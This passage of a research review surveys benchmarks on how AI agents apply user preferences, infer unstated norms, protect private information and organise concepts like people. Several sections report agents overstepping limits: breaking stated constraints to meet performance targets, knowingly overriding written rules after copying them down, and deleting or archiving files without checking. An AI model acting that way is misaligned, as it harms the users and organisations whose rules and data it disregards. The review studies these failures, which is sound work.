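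In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) use BenchPreS and RPEval to separate the two explanations more directly. They first asked small and mid-sized open models only to label each preference "apply" or "suppress". Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled 99% of the unsuitable preferences in BenchPreS. When it wrote the messages, it included the same preferences so freely that it scored 9.44 on a ten-point scale of leakage. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could still recover the right label while the models were preparing to write.

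The researchers then asked for the labels and the answer together. Ministral-3-8B had labelled 84% of the unsuitable preferences in BenchPreS correctly, but now got only 19% right. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model followed a wrong label at least as often as it ignored a correct one. Most of the errors therefore occurred when the model decided whether to apply a preference, before it wrote the answer.

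To see what had changed, Jang and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the two labels:

s = log p(apply) − log p(suppress)

The model applies a preference when s is above zero. Suppose s for the user's taste for spice is 3 when the user eats alone and −1 when a companion shares the bowl. If having to write an answer adds 2 to both scores, they become 5 and 1. The score is still higher when the user eats alone, but the model now applies the preference in both cases. Jang and colleagues found this kind of shift, and subtracting a fixed amount from s reduced leakage while mostly preserving the use of suitable preferences.

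For these models, a bias towards applying preferences explains much of the problem. Misreading also contributes, since the four models without reasoning mislabelled 19% to 34% of the unsuitable preferences in RPEval even when they did not have to write a response. Larger models such as Claude Opus 5 may behave differently.

Agents also fail to act on preferences when they should, so a general instruction to hold back would have a drawback. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested 16 memory systems and found that even the best acted on only about two thirds of the preferences they could recall. In their example, an assistant has a record of a user's peanut allergy but still recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

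### Who decides what is correct

All these scores depend on someone else's view of what the user should want. In BenchPreS, three of the researchers labelled the preferences independently and kept only those on which all three agreed. They also cut the tasks from 49 to 39 by removing those where judgments might vary with social or cultural interpretation, such as a message to an ex-partner about shared responsibilities.

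This makes sense for detecting gross errors, such as sarcasm in a letter to an immigration officer, which hardly anyone wants. But it excludes the cases where an agent would most need information about how its own user sees things. One person may joke with an ex-partner to keep the peace, while another would find any joke insulting. A model could score perfectly on BenchPreS without being able to distinguish between these two users.

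RPEval's labels lean towards a language model's judgments. When human annotators disagreed with the model's label, the researchers showed them the model's reasoning and discarded the item unless they then accepted the label. Feng, Gan and colleagues acknowledge that no perfectly objective standard exists for such labels.

Two annotators checked 200 PairPref pairs after Lu and colleagues had revised the situations in 107 of them. Both agreed with the intended answer in 180 pairs, including all 93 unrevised ones, and both gave the opposite answer in 16. They agreed less about the replies, and both accepted the preference-following reply in only 78.5% of the situations meant for it. Even a model with good judgment might therefore score well below 100% on selection. No human checked the scores for the written answers.

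These tests therefore measure shared judgment about when a preference applies, not one user's construal. The two can differ even within one person, who may do something they consider improper. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), language models let a preference guide the choice in 32.6% of answers about what they would do themselves, but in only 15.3% of answers about what is socially appropriate. The difference was smaller among people.

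In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on their own memories and the other did not. When the model had ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and had no preference in the rest. When the instructions encouraged the model to use memories wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

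When participants had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memories 45% of the time, while two automatic judges chose it 67% and 81% of the time. A benchmark that relied on such judges could reward the over-application that users dislike.

The participants' choices are also an imperfect measure of whether a preference applied. They tended to prefer longer answers with more headings, and when ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time. Because they judged whole answers, they may have rejected one for applying the wrong preference or for being badly written.

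Some users would rather decide for themselves when a known preference should be set aside. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, one person wanted the system to ask before it used a memory, and another wanted to be able to mark memories as outdated or wrong.

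## Agents that do what was asked and break unstated norms

When people make a request, they leave most of their expectations unstated. A coach who asks an agent to send the team list to a tournament organiser would want the children's home addresses removed, but probably wouldn't think to say so. An unstated norm is an expectation about proper conduct that the user holds but has not told the agent. Breaking one differs from over-application, in which the agent misuses something it knows about the user, because here the agent may have no relevant record.

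### Overlooking, overriding and breaking a rule for a score

Suppose the agent sends the complete list, including the addresses. It may have treated the list as a routine attachment and never considered that the addresses were sensitive. It may have considered this and decided the organiser's convenience mattered more. Or the coach may have told it to remove the addresses, and it kept them because its developer scores it on how complete its files are.

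An agent that overlooks the norm has misconstrued the situation, and a better idea of how the coach sees the list would fix the mistake. An agent that notices the norm and overrides it already has that information but gives it too little weight. If it does so because it underestimates how much the coach would mind, it has also misjudged the coach's construal. An agent that breaks a stated rule to get a better score knows what the coach wants. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) found that agents with a performance target broke stated constraints in 0.0% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model.

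### Implicit Intelligence

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), of the company Labelbox, tested 16 models on 205 simple requests to a simulated iPhone. Each request has requirements that the user doesn't mention but the agent can discover by looking around the phone. The requirements fall into four categories:

| Category | Scenarios | Example of a request | What the user leaves unsaid |
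|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | Turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment | Emergency contacts may still need to get through |
| Catastrophic risk | 56 | Delete old documents to free up space | Keep active projects and files without a backup |
| Privacy and security | 46 | Forward an email thread to a new vendor | Remove internal comments about pricing |
| Accessibility | 33 | Set up video calling with a grandmother | The user has impaired vision and needs larger text |

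Claude Opus 4.5 simulated the phone, following a written specification of what each action does. The agent acted one step at a time and passed a scenario only if it met every item on a checklist. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios and met 72.7% of the checklist items on average. Giving models more time to reason made little difference, raising Claude Opus 4.5's score by 1.5 percentage points and lowering GPT-5's by 3.4.

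To find out why agents failed, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 attempts in which the agent met some of the requirements and could have discovered the rest. Many agents had acted without checking the situation first. In one scenario, a user wants captions during a lecture while their iPhone is sending its output to an Apple TV, which has its own caption settings. Most agents turned captions on in the iPhone's settings. Agents skipped this kind of check in 73% of such scenarios. Others made only part of the necessary change, or didn't plan to reverse a change that the user needed only temporarily.

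Some of these failures show a lack of technical knowledge more than a lack of propriety. When two people share a pair of earbuds, for example, the agent should play the full sound in both and centre the balance, but most agents did not centre it. The researchers concede that another scenario, about which language to choose for live captions in Kenya, may test knowledge of the iPhone.

Other failures are more like the coach's team list. When asked to export a youth sports roster for a tournament, agents included home addresses and parents' phone numbers. When asked to archive old documents, 68% archived files awaiting legal review without checking their review status. An agent might know that such files must stay where they are but, because it didn't check, not know that it was archiving one.

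### What the pass rate measures

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter selected the scenarios for difficulty, so the 48.3% is not an estimate of how often agents fail in everyday use. A language model drafted each scenario, a leading model attempted it, and the draft was made harder if the attempt succeeded. Human reviewers then revised the drafts, and the researchers kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed.

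Suppose every leading model handles 950 of 1,000 everyday requests correctly, and on each of the other 50, at least one model fails and at least one succeeds. Only those 50 could enter the benchmark. A model that passed 48.3% of them would fail about 26 of the original 1,000 requests, or 2.6%. The true figure could be higher or lower, since nobody has measured how common such requests are.

The reviewers also removed requirements that seemed peculiar to one author. The benchmark therefore measures expectations that several people share. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that these expectations may not represent those of other cultures or age groups.

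Newer models have not clearly done better. A later leaderboard, Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence* (2026), puts Claude Opus 4.6 first with 53.2%, ahead of the newer Claude Opus 4.7 (45.9%) and GPT-5.4 Pro (43.9%). Each score has a margin of error of nearly seven points, so the order is uncertain. The leaderboard has no results for models from autumn 2026.

A high overall score doesn't guarantee success on a particular request. In one of Labelbox's examples, a user asks the agent to delete old interview recordings. Four are past the 90-day retention limit, but two of them are attached to unfinished tasks in the Reminders app. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro deleted all four. Gemini 3 Flash, which passed only 30.2% of scenarios overall, checked the reminders and deleted only the two that weren't needed for unfinished tasks.

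### NormAct and the difference between noticing and knowing

An agent that breaks an unstated norm may not know the norm, or may know it but fail to notice that it applies. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two with embodied agents, which plan the actions of a body in a physical or simulated world. Their benchmark has 550 simulated scenes, each with an ordinary goal that the agent can reach in an acceptable or an unacceptable way. To get across a road, for example, it might use the crosswalk or go straight through traffic.

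The norms fall into five types: public rules (such as queuing), etiquette (not interrupting), responsibility for shared resources (turning off a tap), privacy and ownership (staying out of private rooms), and social relationships (giving priority to an elder). Evidence that a norm applies is always visible, but the instructions don't mention the norm.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro planned their actions in every scene three times, once without guidance, once with a broad hint such as "traffic rules", and once with the specific rule. The table gives averages for the three models as percentages of all attempts. The last two columns show how often a classifier attributed a failure to not identifying the norm, and how often to pursuing either the goal or the norm at the expense of the other.

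| Guidance | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and reached the goal | Didn't identify the norm | Sacrificed one for the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% | 47.3% | 6.8% |
| Broad hint | 43.9% | 34.5% | 32.8% | 18.0% |
| Specific rule | 63.8% | 50.6% | 12.5% | 21.9% |

Without guidance, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of attempts, usually by breaking the norm. They stayed out of private rooms 0.7% of the time, compared with 71.3% when they were given the rule, so they were often able to comply.

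The last column rises because an agent can't weigh a norm against its goal until it has noticed the norm. If agents noticed norms more reliably, many failures would disappear, but others would be exposed. Even when given the specific rule, the models both followed it and reached the goal in only about half of the attempts.

Zhao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro other kinds of help. A written description of the relevant objects and their positions, which didn't mention any norm, raised compliance from 21.6% to 67.1%, nearly as high as stating the rule did (70.4%). Five general norms retrieved from a collection of 150,000 raised it only to 24.5%.

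Gemini evidently had most of the norms already, since it could supply them once it was given the relevant facts. It had trouble picking those facts out from everything else in view. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a person chose which facts to describe, and mentioning an object suggests that it matters. Also, nobody checked whether the retrieved norms were relevant to the scene, so a better search might have helped more.

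### Noticing a rule and overriding it

An agent may notice a norm and still break it. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models office work in seven invented organisations. In each of 97 scenarios, the agent can finish the job only by breaking a rule that the user has no authority to waive. The user states the rule in one version, while in another it appears only in an internal document that the agent has to read.

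The models broke 4.7% of the rules when users stated them and 32.2% when the same rules appeared in documents. These rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6% in runs where the researchers told the models not to stop until the job was done and sent them back to work up to six times if they stopped.

The agents had rarely missed the rules they broke. In the runs with this added pressure, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In a sample of such violations, 89% of the agents had written the rule down before they acted. The agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason for breaking a rule.

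In one case, a research payment needed two signatures and had only one. The procedure allowed an exception for payments that a bank had returned, but no bank had returned this one. Gemma 4 12B noted that condition but used the exception anyway. When the user stated the rule, the same model refused to pay, even after the software sent it back to work six times.

The user hasn't mentioned these rules, but they are written down, so they are not fully unstated norms. A fuller description of the situation would be little help to an agent that has already copied out the rule. The problem seems to be how much weight the agent gives to the user's request. Without added pressure, half of the models broke 50% to 66% of the document rules, and the other half broke 0.5% to 6.2%. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models.

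### Contextual integrity

Many unstated norms concern personal information. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argues that the norms of the setting in which someone shared information still apply to it elsewhere, and that moving it to another setting can violate privacy even if it was never a secret. She calls respect for these norms contextual integrity.

Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, distinguishes two kinds of norms in the theory. Norms of appropriateness determine which information belongs in a setting. A patient may tell a doctor about a physical condition, for example, but the doctor is not entitled to know the patient's salary. Norms of distribution determine who may pass the information on, and to whom. A summary from the arts festival Ars Electronica also lists people's roles and "principles of transmission" among the theory's key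 elements. One such principle is confidentiality, which binds a doctor but not a neighbour who hears the same information.

Suppose Ana has told her agent about a hospital appointment so it will keep the afternoon free. This time it accepts the retirement dinner for her and adds that she may be late because she is coming from the hospital. The message is true and might spare her an awkward entrance. But she shared the information for scheduling, and her former supervisor now knows something about her health.

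A list of secrets would not solve this, because the agent should mention the appointment when arranging her transport. It has to judge what belongs in each message. The norms in Nissenbaum's theory come from social settings rather than individuals, so they give the agent only a starting point. Ana may have discussed her health with this supervisor for years, in which case she wouldn't mind the agent mentioning the appointment.

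### What assistants reveal from memory

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models respect unstated norms when they have a long memory of the user. The benchmark has ten invented people, each with an average of 147 remembered facts, and the model writes messages for them. A request to a financial adviser, for example, should include the person's income but not their high blood pressure.

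GPT-5 decided which facts belonged in which message by judging each combination from three viewpoints: those of a person who guards their privacy closely, a person who is pragmatic about it, and a person who is unconcerned. To focus on clear violations, the researchers kept only the judgments that were the same from all three viewpoints.

They count a fact as leaked if the model reveals it even once where it doesn't belong. If the chance of a leak is p each time and the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one leak in n occasions is

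1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fact has a 2% chance of leaking on each occasion, it has an 87% chance of leaking within 100 occasions. A low leak rate for a single message can therefore still mean a high risk over a year's use. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When it attempted every task five times, it leaked 25.1% in total.

Among the eight models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, the totals over five attempts ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. But GPT-4o's restraint also meant that it included only 43.9% of the facts its messages needed, compared with 56.6% for GPT-5. Instructions to protect privacy tended to make models share everything or nothing. Models often chose the right subject but the wrong details within it. For example, an agent might tell a landlord about the user's debts as well as their income.

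GPT-5 broke norms that it had identified when asked directly. It didn't apply them when writing the message, just as a model can label a preference as unsuitable and still use it. Because GPT-5 identified the norms, the standard in *CIMemories* is a language model's view of what people expect. The results are also hard to reproduce, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), because much of the released data lacks labels.

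Later work suggests that training can raise or lower these figures. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a method that kept a small model's leaks below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before training. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the benchmark to show that further training for a harmless purpose can make a model worse at telling necessary from inappropriate uses of its memory.

### Agents that fill in forms

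An agent that operates a phone can disclose information by typing it into an app. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?*, built ten imitation apps for services such as food delivery and medical appointments. The apps record everything an agent types, even in forms it never submits. They gave five models 300 tasks and checked whether the models asked permission to use data the task didn't need, entered a phone number or email address again in a promotional box, or filled in optional personal fields.

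Each run received a privacy score between 0 and 1. The last column shows how often the agent finished the task with a score of at least 0.7.

| Model | Finished the task | Finished it and respected privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8% | 47.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 76.0% | 47.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.2% | 45.2% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 57.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.4% | 22.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 finished far more tasks than Kimi K2.5, but the two performed almost equally when the measure included privacy. Agents that get further into an app have more chances to disclose something, so an agent can look discreet just because it failed early.

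Every model did worst on optional fields, such as a date of birth between two required entries. The agent already had the information, needed no permission to use it, and wasn't being tricked. Tang and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards completion. The agent may see an empty box as unfinished work even when the user considers it optional. But the apps record only what the agent typed, so the results can't show whether it overlooked the norm or thought a full form would be more helpful. Some users would also want the field filled in, for instance if a clinic uses the date of birth to find their records.

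### Asking before acting

An agent doesn't have to infer every norm if it can ask. If the agent had asked Ana, "Shall I decline your former supervisor's retirement dinner?", she could have stopped the refusal. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter did not let their agents ask the user anything, because people often want background tasks to run without interruption. Their pass rates are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would do if it could check.

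Asking takes the user's time, and in principle an agent should ask when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that acting would be a mistake, L is the cost of the mistake, and c is the cost of the question. Suppose a question takes a minute of Ana's time, and a wrong refusal costs her two hours of apologies and rearranging. Her agent should then ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 120.

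But the agent has only its own estimate of p. If it has classified the retirement dinner as casual, it might put the chance of a mistake at 1 in 1,000 and send the refusal without asking. The calculation is correct, but the estimate comes from the same construal that caused the problem. Tang and colleagues gave their agents a way to ask the user questions, but an agent that sees the date of birth as just another form field has no reason to ask about it.

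A fixed rule avoids this, because the agent doesn't have to notice anything unusual. If Ana's agent had to confirm every refusal and proposed 200 refusals a year, the questions would take her 200 minutes. Asking would be worthwhile if it prevented two wrong refusals, provided she kept reading the questions. People who get many similar requests may start to approve them without reading them. The simulated user in Tang and colleagues' tests granted every request for permission, including the unnecessary ones.

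The wording of the agent's question also affects the answer. A user is likely to say yes to "Shall I delete the four recordings that are past the 90-day limit?" They would be more likely to object if the agent mentioned that two of the recordings belong to unfinished tasks, but the agent must have checked the reminders to know this. A fixed rule also covers only the kinds of action someone thought of in advance. For example, a rule about refusals would not have stopped Ana's agent from mentioning the hospital when it accepted.

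## Comparing representations through similarity and categorisation judgments

An agent that groups Ana's invitations differently from how she does will ask her about the wrong ones. A researcher can check for this difference by asking Ana and the agent which invitations are alike and comparing their answers. This comparison measures representational alignment, the degree to which two minds or systems organise the same items in the same way.

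People can judge similarity without saying what they want. If Ana says the retirement dinner is more like her niece's piano recital than like a pizza evening, she hasn't said whether she would enjoy any of them. A friend who resents every obligation could give the same answer. Similarity judgments can still reflect preferences, though, because some people may group events by how much they look forward to them.

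### Rating, choosing and sorting

In pairwise rating, a person scores every pair of items, for example from 1 (very different) to 9 (very similar). Since n items make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, four invitations make six. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) uses 360 photographs of rocks, which make 64,620 pairs, and most of those pairs had only one or two human ratings.

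People and models also use rating scales differently. GPT-4o's similarity ratings for the rocks were lower than people's until the researchers told it to use the middle of the scale more. Its ratings under the old and new instructions correlated at 0.923, so the change hardly affected which pairs it rated as more similar.

Asking people to choose between items avoids the need for a rating scale. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and picks the two that are most alike. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. In Li, Groos and Bent (2026), *Aligned Machine*, 115 people instead saw two pairs at a time and chose the pair whose items were more alike. The 12 models tested, of a kind that search engines use to find related text and images, only partly matched these choices.

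In free sorting, people put items into as many piles as they like, and researchers count how often two items end up in the same pile. Sorting is quick, but one person's piles show only whether two items belong together, not how similar they are. The multi-arrangement task captures degrees of similarity by having people place items on a screen, with similar ones closer together. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) uses such arrangements from 20 people for 118 photographs and from another 20 people for two sets of 144.

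### Representational similarity analysis

Suppose Ana has four invitations: the retirement dinner, a pizza evening, her niece's recital and a jazz concert with friends. She groups them by obligation, and her agent groups them by activity. Both rate how different each pair is, from 0 (the same) to 10 (completely different).

| Pair | Ana | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner and pizza | 8 | 1 |
| Dinner and recital | 2 | 8 |
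| Dinner and jazz | 9 | 7 |
| Pizza and recital | 9 | 9 |
| Pizza and jazz | 3 | 8 |
| Recital and jazz | 7 | 2 |

Representational similarity analysis compares the two sets of answers in three steps:

1. Put Ana's ratings in a dissimilarity matrix, a grid with one row and one column for each invitation. The cell where two invitations meet shows how different they are.
2. Build the same matrix for the agent.
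3. Correlate the cells above the diagonal of one matrix with those of the other.

The third step uses only this "upper triangle" because the diagonal compares each invitation with itself and the lower triangle repeats the upper one. The six rows of the table contain the two upper triangles, whose correlation is −0.30. Halving all of Ana's ratings wouldn't change this correlation, so it doesn't matter if she uses the scale more cautiously than the agent.

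If they sorted the invitations into piles instead, Ana would put the dinner with the recital and the pizza with the jazz, while the agent would put the dinner with the pizza and the recital with the jazz. Scoring each pair 0 for the same pile and 1 for different piles gives a correlation of −0.5 between the two sorts.

Six pairs are too few for a reliable measurement. If the agent changed only its rating for the dinner and recital pair from 8 to 2, the correlation of the ratings would rise from −0.30 to 0.19.

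### The odd-one-out model

Odd-one-out choices don't give a distance for each pair, so researchers estimate one with a model. It represents each item as a vector, a list of numbers that say how strongly the item has each of several properties. Here are possible vectors for three of the invitations, with the numbers standing for obligation, food and music:

| Invitation | Ana | Agent |
|---|---|---|
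| Retirement dinner | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| Pizza evening | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Piano recital | (2, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 2) |

The similarity of two items is the dot product of their vectors, which is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position. For Ana, the dinner and the recital have a similarity of 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 4. The similarity is 1 for the dinner and the pizza evening, and 0 for the pizza evening and the recital.

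A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If x, y and z are the vectors of the three items, the probability that the person leaves out the third is

exp(x·y) / (exp(x·y) + exp(x·z) + exp(y·z))

Ana therefore leaves out the pizza evening with a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰), or 94%. With the agent's vectors, the dinner and the pizza evening score 4, so the agent leaves out the recital with the same probability.

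Researchers infer the vectors from the choices. A computer starts with random numbers in each vector and adjusts them to make the observed choices as probable as possible. In the most widely used version, no number can be negative, and a penalty pushes most numbers towards zero. Each property then applies to only some of the items, which makes it easier to name.

### 4.7 million judgments about objects

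Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, applied this method to people and two AI models. The human data came from 12,340 people who had made 4.7 million odd-one-out choices among photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. Those choices amount to only about 0.44% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets.

The researchers gave the same triplets to ChatGPT-3.5 as names with short descriptions and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as photographs. They used each model's choices to estimate vectors with 66 dimensions, to match the 66 already known for people. They named each dimension after what its highest-scoring objects had in common, such as being animals, food or electronics.

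Of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions, 31 correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, as did 42 of Gemini's. Both models made some finer distinctions than people did, such as separating vegetables from other food. People relied more on colour and shape, with dimensions for red, white and tubular things. In some triplets, people matched two objects because both were red, while ChatGPT relied only on the objects' function or category.

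Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found a similar limitation across about 4,442 words. Text-only models matched human ratings better on features unrelated to the senses and movement than on features that depend on them. This is mildly encouraging for Ana, since obligation doesn't depend on the senses, but the study tested words, which are much simpler than an invitation.

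In Du and colleagues' study, Gemini's vectors reached 85.9% of the "noise ceiling", the best score a prediction can reach given how consistently the same question gets the same answer. This measures how well the vectors summarise Gemini's own choices, not how often Gemini agreed with people. The vectors based on people's choices predicted 64.1% of those choices, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The ceiling was only 67.2%, because different people often choose differently from the same triplet.

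Du and colleagues also compared the vectors with brain scans of four people viewing photographs of natural scenes. They built a dissimilarity matrix for the photographs from each set of vectors and another from the activity in each small region of the brain. Gemini's matrices matched the brain data about 85% as well as those based on human choices did, and ChatGPT's about 60% as well. The vectors captured activity particularly well in regions that respond to bodies, places and faces.

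When the researchers instead used the vectors to predict activity at each point in the brain, ChatGPT reached 90% of the human level and Gemini almost equalled it. The size of the match therefore depends heavily on the method. The photographs of scenes had no odd-one-out data, so the researchers estimated their vectors with another AI model, CLIP. This may have made the three sets of vectors look more alike than they are.

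### Which models organise objects as people do

Du and colleagues tested two models that are now old. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared 77 open models to find out which model features are associated with human-like representations. Each model answered 35,000 questions, such as whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car, about 128 of the objects Du and colleagues used.

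The researchers turned the answers into a 30-dimensional map of the objects. They then shifted, rotated and resized it to fit the human map as closely as possible, a method called Procrustes analysis. The score is the share of the variation in the human map that the fitted map explains.

Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, was the strongest predictor of a high score. Larger models also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.45, but size had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for other features, such as the width of the models' internal layers. Instruction tuning also mattered when the researchers repeated the test with 213 words for emotions.

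Studdiford and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational, since they trained none of the models. Instruction tuning may also improve a model's score without changing how it organises objects. A model that often misunderstands the question gives erratic answers, and the map built from those answers will be poor even if the model's representations are good.

Models trained on images as well as text did no better, and did slightly worse once the researchers accounted for other features. This seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that Gemini was closer to people than ChatGPT was. But Du and colleagues showed Gemini the photographs that people had judged, while Studdiford and colleagues asked all their questions in words. A model may benefit more from seeing an object's colour during a test than from having seen many images during training.

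### Matching ratings with a different structure

A model's ratings can have the same average as people's even when the model groups the items differently. Suppose people rate three idioms 8, 2 and 2 for funniness, and a model rates them 2, 2 and 8. Both sets of ratings average 4, but people group the second idiom with the third, while the model groups it with the first.

In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 240 sentences. Half were sensible examples of six kinds of language, including idioms, sarcasm and Gen Z slang ("This food is gas"). The other half were altered versions ("The gas is food"). Each of 211 students rated about 32 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether the sentence was sarcastic or concerning. Four language models rated all 240 sentences.

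To compare ratings, the researchers averaged the answers to each question for each kind of sentence and correlated people's averages with the model's. To compare structure, they treated each sentence's 40 ratings as a vector and calculated the distance between every pair of sentences. This produced a 240-by-240 matrix for people and one for each model, and they correlated the upper triangles separately for each kind of sentence.

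The table gives the overall correlations with people when the models had to give a rating from 1 to 10 and justify it in one sentence.

| Model | Match in ratings | Match in structure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.30 | 0.19 |

All four models matched people's ratings better than their structure, except Llama with simpler instructions, which scored 0.31 for ratings and 0.49 for structure. The models generally did better on plain and emotional sentences than on idioms and slang. Bollepally and colleagues suggest that a model may take idioms too literally, whereas emotional sentences often state the feeling outright. Newer and larger versions of Gemma did not consistently match people better. Between the smallest and largest versions, the match in structure for emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31.

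But the two columns aren't directly comparable. The ratings are averages over many sentences, which removes much of the random variation, while the structure depends on ratings of individual sentences. Some of the drop from 0.76 to 0.64 could therefore be noise. Comparing two halves of the human participants should show how much, but the article gives two different ranges for their match in structure, 0.95 to 1.00 and 0.75 to 0.85. If the lower range is right, GPT-4 was fairly close to the best possible score.

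The result still matters for testing agents, because an agent could match Ana's average ratings of her invitations for pleasantness and formality and still confuse the invitations she can decline with the ones she can't.

### Similarity depends on the purpose

Two items can be alike in one respect and different in another, so there is no single correct answer to which of Ana's invitations are similar. The retirement dinner belongs with the recital when she is deciding what she can decline, but with the pizza evening when she is deciding whether to eat before leaving home.

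*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem through earlier psychology. In 1977, Amos Tversky rejected the idea that similarity is a distance on a fixed map, because people's judgments change with the context and with the direction of the comparison. Someone may judge A to be more like B than B is like A, but a distance is the same in both directions. In 1986, Robert Nosofsky showed that maps can still predict judgments very well if the weight of each dimension varies with the context.

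The third item in an odd-one-out question gives some context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) points out that people may pair a tomato with milk when the third item is a table, because both are food, but may pair the milk with wine when wine replaces the table, because both are drinks. The researchers therefore showed each object alongside many different ones. This produces a good general-purpose representation, but it averages over the purposes a person might have.

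Born and colleagues tested a model that adjusts to context. They used data from people who had seen one image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. The researchers turned these choices into odd-one-out questions, with the central image as the context. One question used images of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model that ignores context picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. When the central image is a deer, people pick the canoe, because the other two images contain animals.

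The new model weights each visual feature according to the central image. It predicted people's choices up to 15% more accurately than a model with fixed weights. The same approach could apply to decisions about invitations, though an image of a deer is a much simpler context. A researcher who wants to know how Ana decides which invitations to decline should ask which ones are alike *for that purpose*.

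People's answers may also be more stable across tasks than a model's. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used feature lists and similarity choices to estimate how people and language models organise 30 concepts. The structure was coherent across these tasks for people but not for models. Newer models may be more consistent, but a match on one task is not enough to show that a model organises concepts in a stable way.

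### When fitting hides a difference

Before comparing a model's vectors with people's choices, researchers often adjust the vectors to predict those choices better. This can hide differences between the model and the person. For example, doubling the numbers for obligation in Ana's agent and halving those for food and music produces exactly Ana's vectors. The adjusted agent would predict her choices perfectly, even though the unadjusted agent still groups the dinner with the pizza evening.

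Such adjustments are useful because, as Sanders and colleagues argue, correlating whole matrices can understate how much two systems have in common. The systems may use the same dimensions but weight them differently. After fitting, GPT-4o's map of the rocks matched people's closely on lightness (0.93) and shininess (0.91), but poorly on whether a rock was reddish or greenish (0.32). The last figure rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave GPT-4o's map two more dimensions, so the model did have information about hue.

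The weights matter, however, for an agent that makes decisions. Ana's agent has some information about obligation, but gives it too little weight to group the dinner correctly. An unfitted comparison shows which information the agent uses, while a fitted one shows what it could use.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether fitting can also lead researchers to choose the wrong model. They fitted each of 20 image-processing models to 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices, then used each fitted model to generate artificial choices with as much random variation as people show. For each set of artificial choices, they refitted all 20 original models and compared how well they predicted the choices. The model that had generated the choices should have predicted them best.

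The model that had generated the artificial choices ranked first less than 80% of the time, even with 4.2 million choices to learn from. With 100,000, which is more typical of experiments, it ranked first less than half the time. The errors were systematic, as one version of CLIP repeatedly ranked first on choices that other models had generated. Limiting every model to 500 features did not help, perhaps because the adjustment could still change 250,000 numbers.

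Allowing less adjustment made it easier to identify the right model, but all the models then predicted human choices less well. Avitan and Golan suggest using items on which the models disagree. For Ana's agent, a question about the dinner, the pizza evening and the recital is useful because the two ways of grouping them give different answers. A question about the dinner, the recital and a dental appointment would be less useful, since both ways of grouping might leave out the appointment.

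### Objects, averages and social situations

Most of this research concerns objects, and its results may not hold even for other things people can see. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o and people made the same choice for only 47% of triplets of materials, compared with 33% expected by chance.

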